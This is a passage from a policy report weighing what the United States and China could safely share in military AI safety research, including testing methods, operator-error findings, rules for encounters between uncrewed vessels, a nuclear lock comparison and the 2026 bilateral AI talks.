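Rivals also have more reason to trust a tool they built together. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner could plant a flaw in the tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for reporting one. They mostly record what all the parties already know, and the parties can write them without access to each other's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests.

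Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computer that runs safety experiments can also help build a dangerous model. Evaluations can involve secrets, for example when testers check whether a model would help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in either area.

These conclusions are the judgement of 22 authors, all at Western institutions. Chinese researchers might rank the dangers differently. The paper also compares risks but not benefits, so research in an area could be safe to share and still do little good.

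Cooperation between scientists is already common. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### What could rivals share about the three gaps?

The table below applies Bucknall and colleagues' four risks to the three research gaps. The ratings are this report's own, since Bucknall and colleagues did not rate research on military systems. The table separates general knowledge from facts about particular weapons and crews because the risks of sharing them are so different.

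| What rivals might share | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Creates a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods of testing | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Test results for fielded systems | Low | High | High | High |
| General findings on operator error | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Error rates of serving crews | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Rules for encounters between machines | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

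Many testing methods are already public, and some, such as the formula for calculating how many trials are needed, contain no information about any particular weapon. Sharing better methods would still have a drawback, because a rival that had struggled to test its weapons could approve them sooner, as WestExec hoped the United States would.

Software that finds pictures that a classifier gets wrong is as useful to an attacker as to a tester, so rivals should probably share ways of measuring robustness but not collections of working attacks. Each side should also gather its own test data, because a partner that knew of a fault could supply thousands of pictures that never trigger it.

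The case for sharing general research on operator error is stronger, because such research needs no military secrets, as the aircraft identification experiment with civilians showed. If it helps a Chinese officer to reject a false warning of an American attack, Americans benefit at least as much as the Chinese do. Better supervision would also make the rival's forces somewhat more effective, but fewer false alarms seem to justify that. Sharing the error rates of serving crews would be riskier. If an enemy knew that a crew catches half as many false tracks in the sixth hour of a shift as in the first, it would know when to send decoys.

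Rules for encounters between machines are the closest match to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols. Two navies could agree on a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels, or on a signal that means a vessel has malfunctioned, without showing each other any code. Each navy could check the distance with its own radar. A promise about the software is much harder to check, because the owner can quickly change the code.

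An agreed rule also lets each side respond more strongly than it could if it tried to prevent escalation alone. If both navies limit automatic responses to 0.8 times the move they are answering, the product of the two ratios is at most 0.64. A navy acting alone against an opponent that responds at 1.2 times would have to limit its own responses to about 0.53 times to get the same product. The table lists the chance of harm as medium because an opponent that knows the limits can act up to them.

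The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their militaries met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and reviewed how well both sides had followed these rules, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the working group concentrated on "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". A pilot knows roughly what unprofessional flying is, but an engineer would need distances, speeds and time limits to put the same rule into software. Working out which values keep the interaction between two machines stable is a research problem, and the answers would be useful to both sides.

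### The nuclear lock comparison

The United States faced a version of this dilemma in the early 1960s, after it developed permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Giving them to the Soviet Union would make an accidental war less likely, but it would also help an enemy manage its arsenal. The United States shared the basic designs. Bucknall and colleagues say it could do so because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

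This is a good argument against refusing all cooperation with an enemy, but it applies poorly to most research on military AI. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but a classifier that mistakes fewer buses for missile launchers is also better at finding launchers. Safety and performance are often the same property in AI, so a government can't easily share one without the other.

AI safety advice is also harder to share without revealing how the system works. An engineer could describe an early lock without describing the bomb, but useful advice on why a neural network fails may require details of its data and design. The bomb also changes slowly, while developers may retrain a model every few weeks. Safety advice about the old version may not apply to the new one, so the two sides would have to keep cooperating, even during crises.

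The comparison works better for safeguards that are separate from the model. One example is the program described earlier that blocks an agent's riskier actions until an officer approves them. Its general design is fairly simple and doesn't help the agent choose better targets. A government could publish that design while keeping its list of blocked actions secret. Even so, defining an unauthorised nuclear detonation is much easier than listing every order that an AI agent should not give by itself.

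### What have the United States and China agreed?

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. High-level contact resumed in 2026. On September 24, China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

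Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments described the agreement similarly, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both said the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and China calls AI.

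The United States and China have since emphasised different things. Bessent suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

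The White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

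The channel could still help researchers. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argues that notifications are needed to build a collection of cases, without which nobody could learn how the risks develop. It calls for the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly. These are all protocols as Bucknall and colleagues use the term, so they are among the safer things for rivals to work on.

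Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

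TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and what the person must do. Otherwise, the understanding could mean as little as the US policy of "positive human control" over Patriot, which is undefined.

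It is unclear from public reports whether the separate dialogue due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month.

The agenda item closest to research is an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which Bessent said on November 10 he expected (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be useful, but it would only share what testers already know. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. Shared computing infrastructure looks especially unlikely. On November 16 the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American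 chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The way the talks are organised is another obstacle. Economic officials lead the AI dialogue, while military officers discuss encounters at sea and crisis communications in separate working groups. Rules for uncrewed vessels need both kinds of expertise, and neither side has announced where they will be discussed. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times cites a report that progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves.

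A modest joint study would be possible even under these conditions. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Researchers from each country could write a dozen such scenarios about invented states, exchange them, and mark where in each they would mistake the other side's malfunction for an attack. They would need no models, code or combat records. If the two sets of answers differed widely, the governments would know which misunderstandings their incident channel has to prevent.
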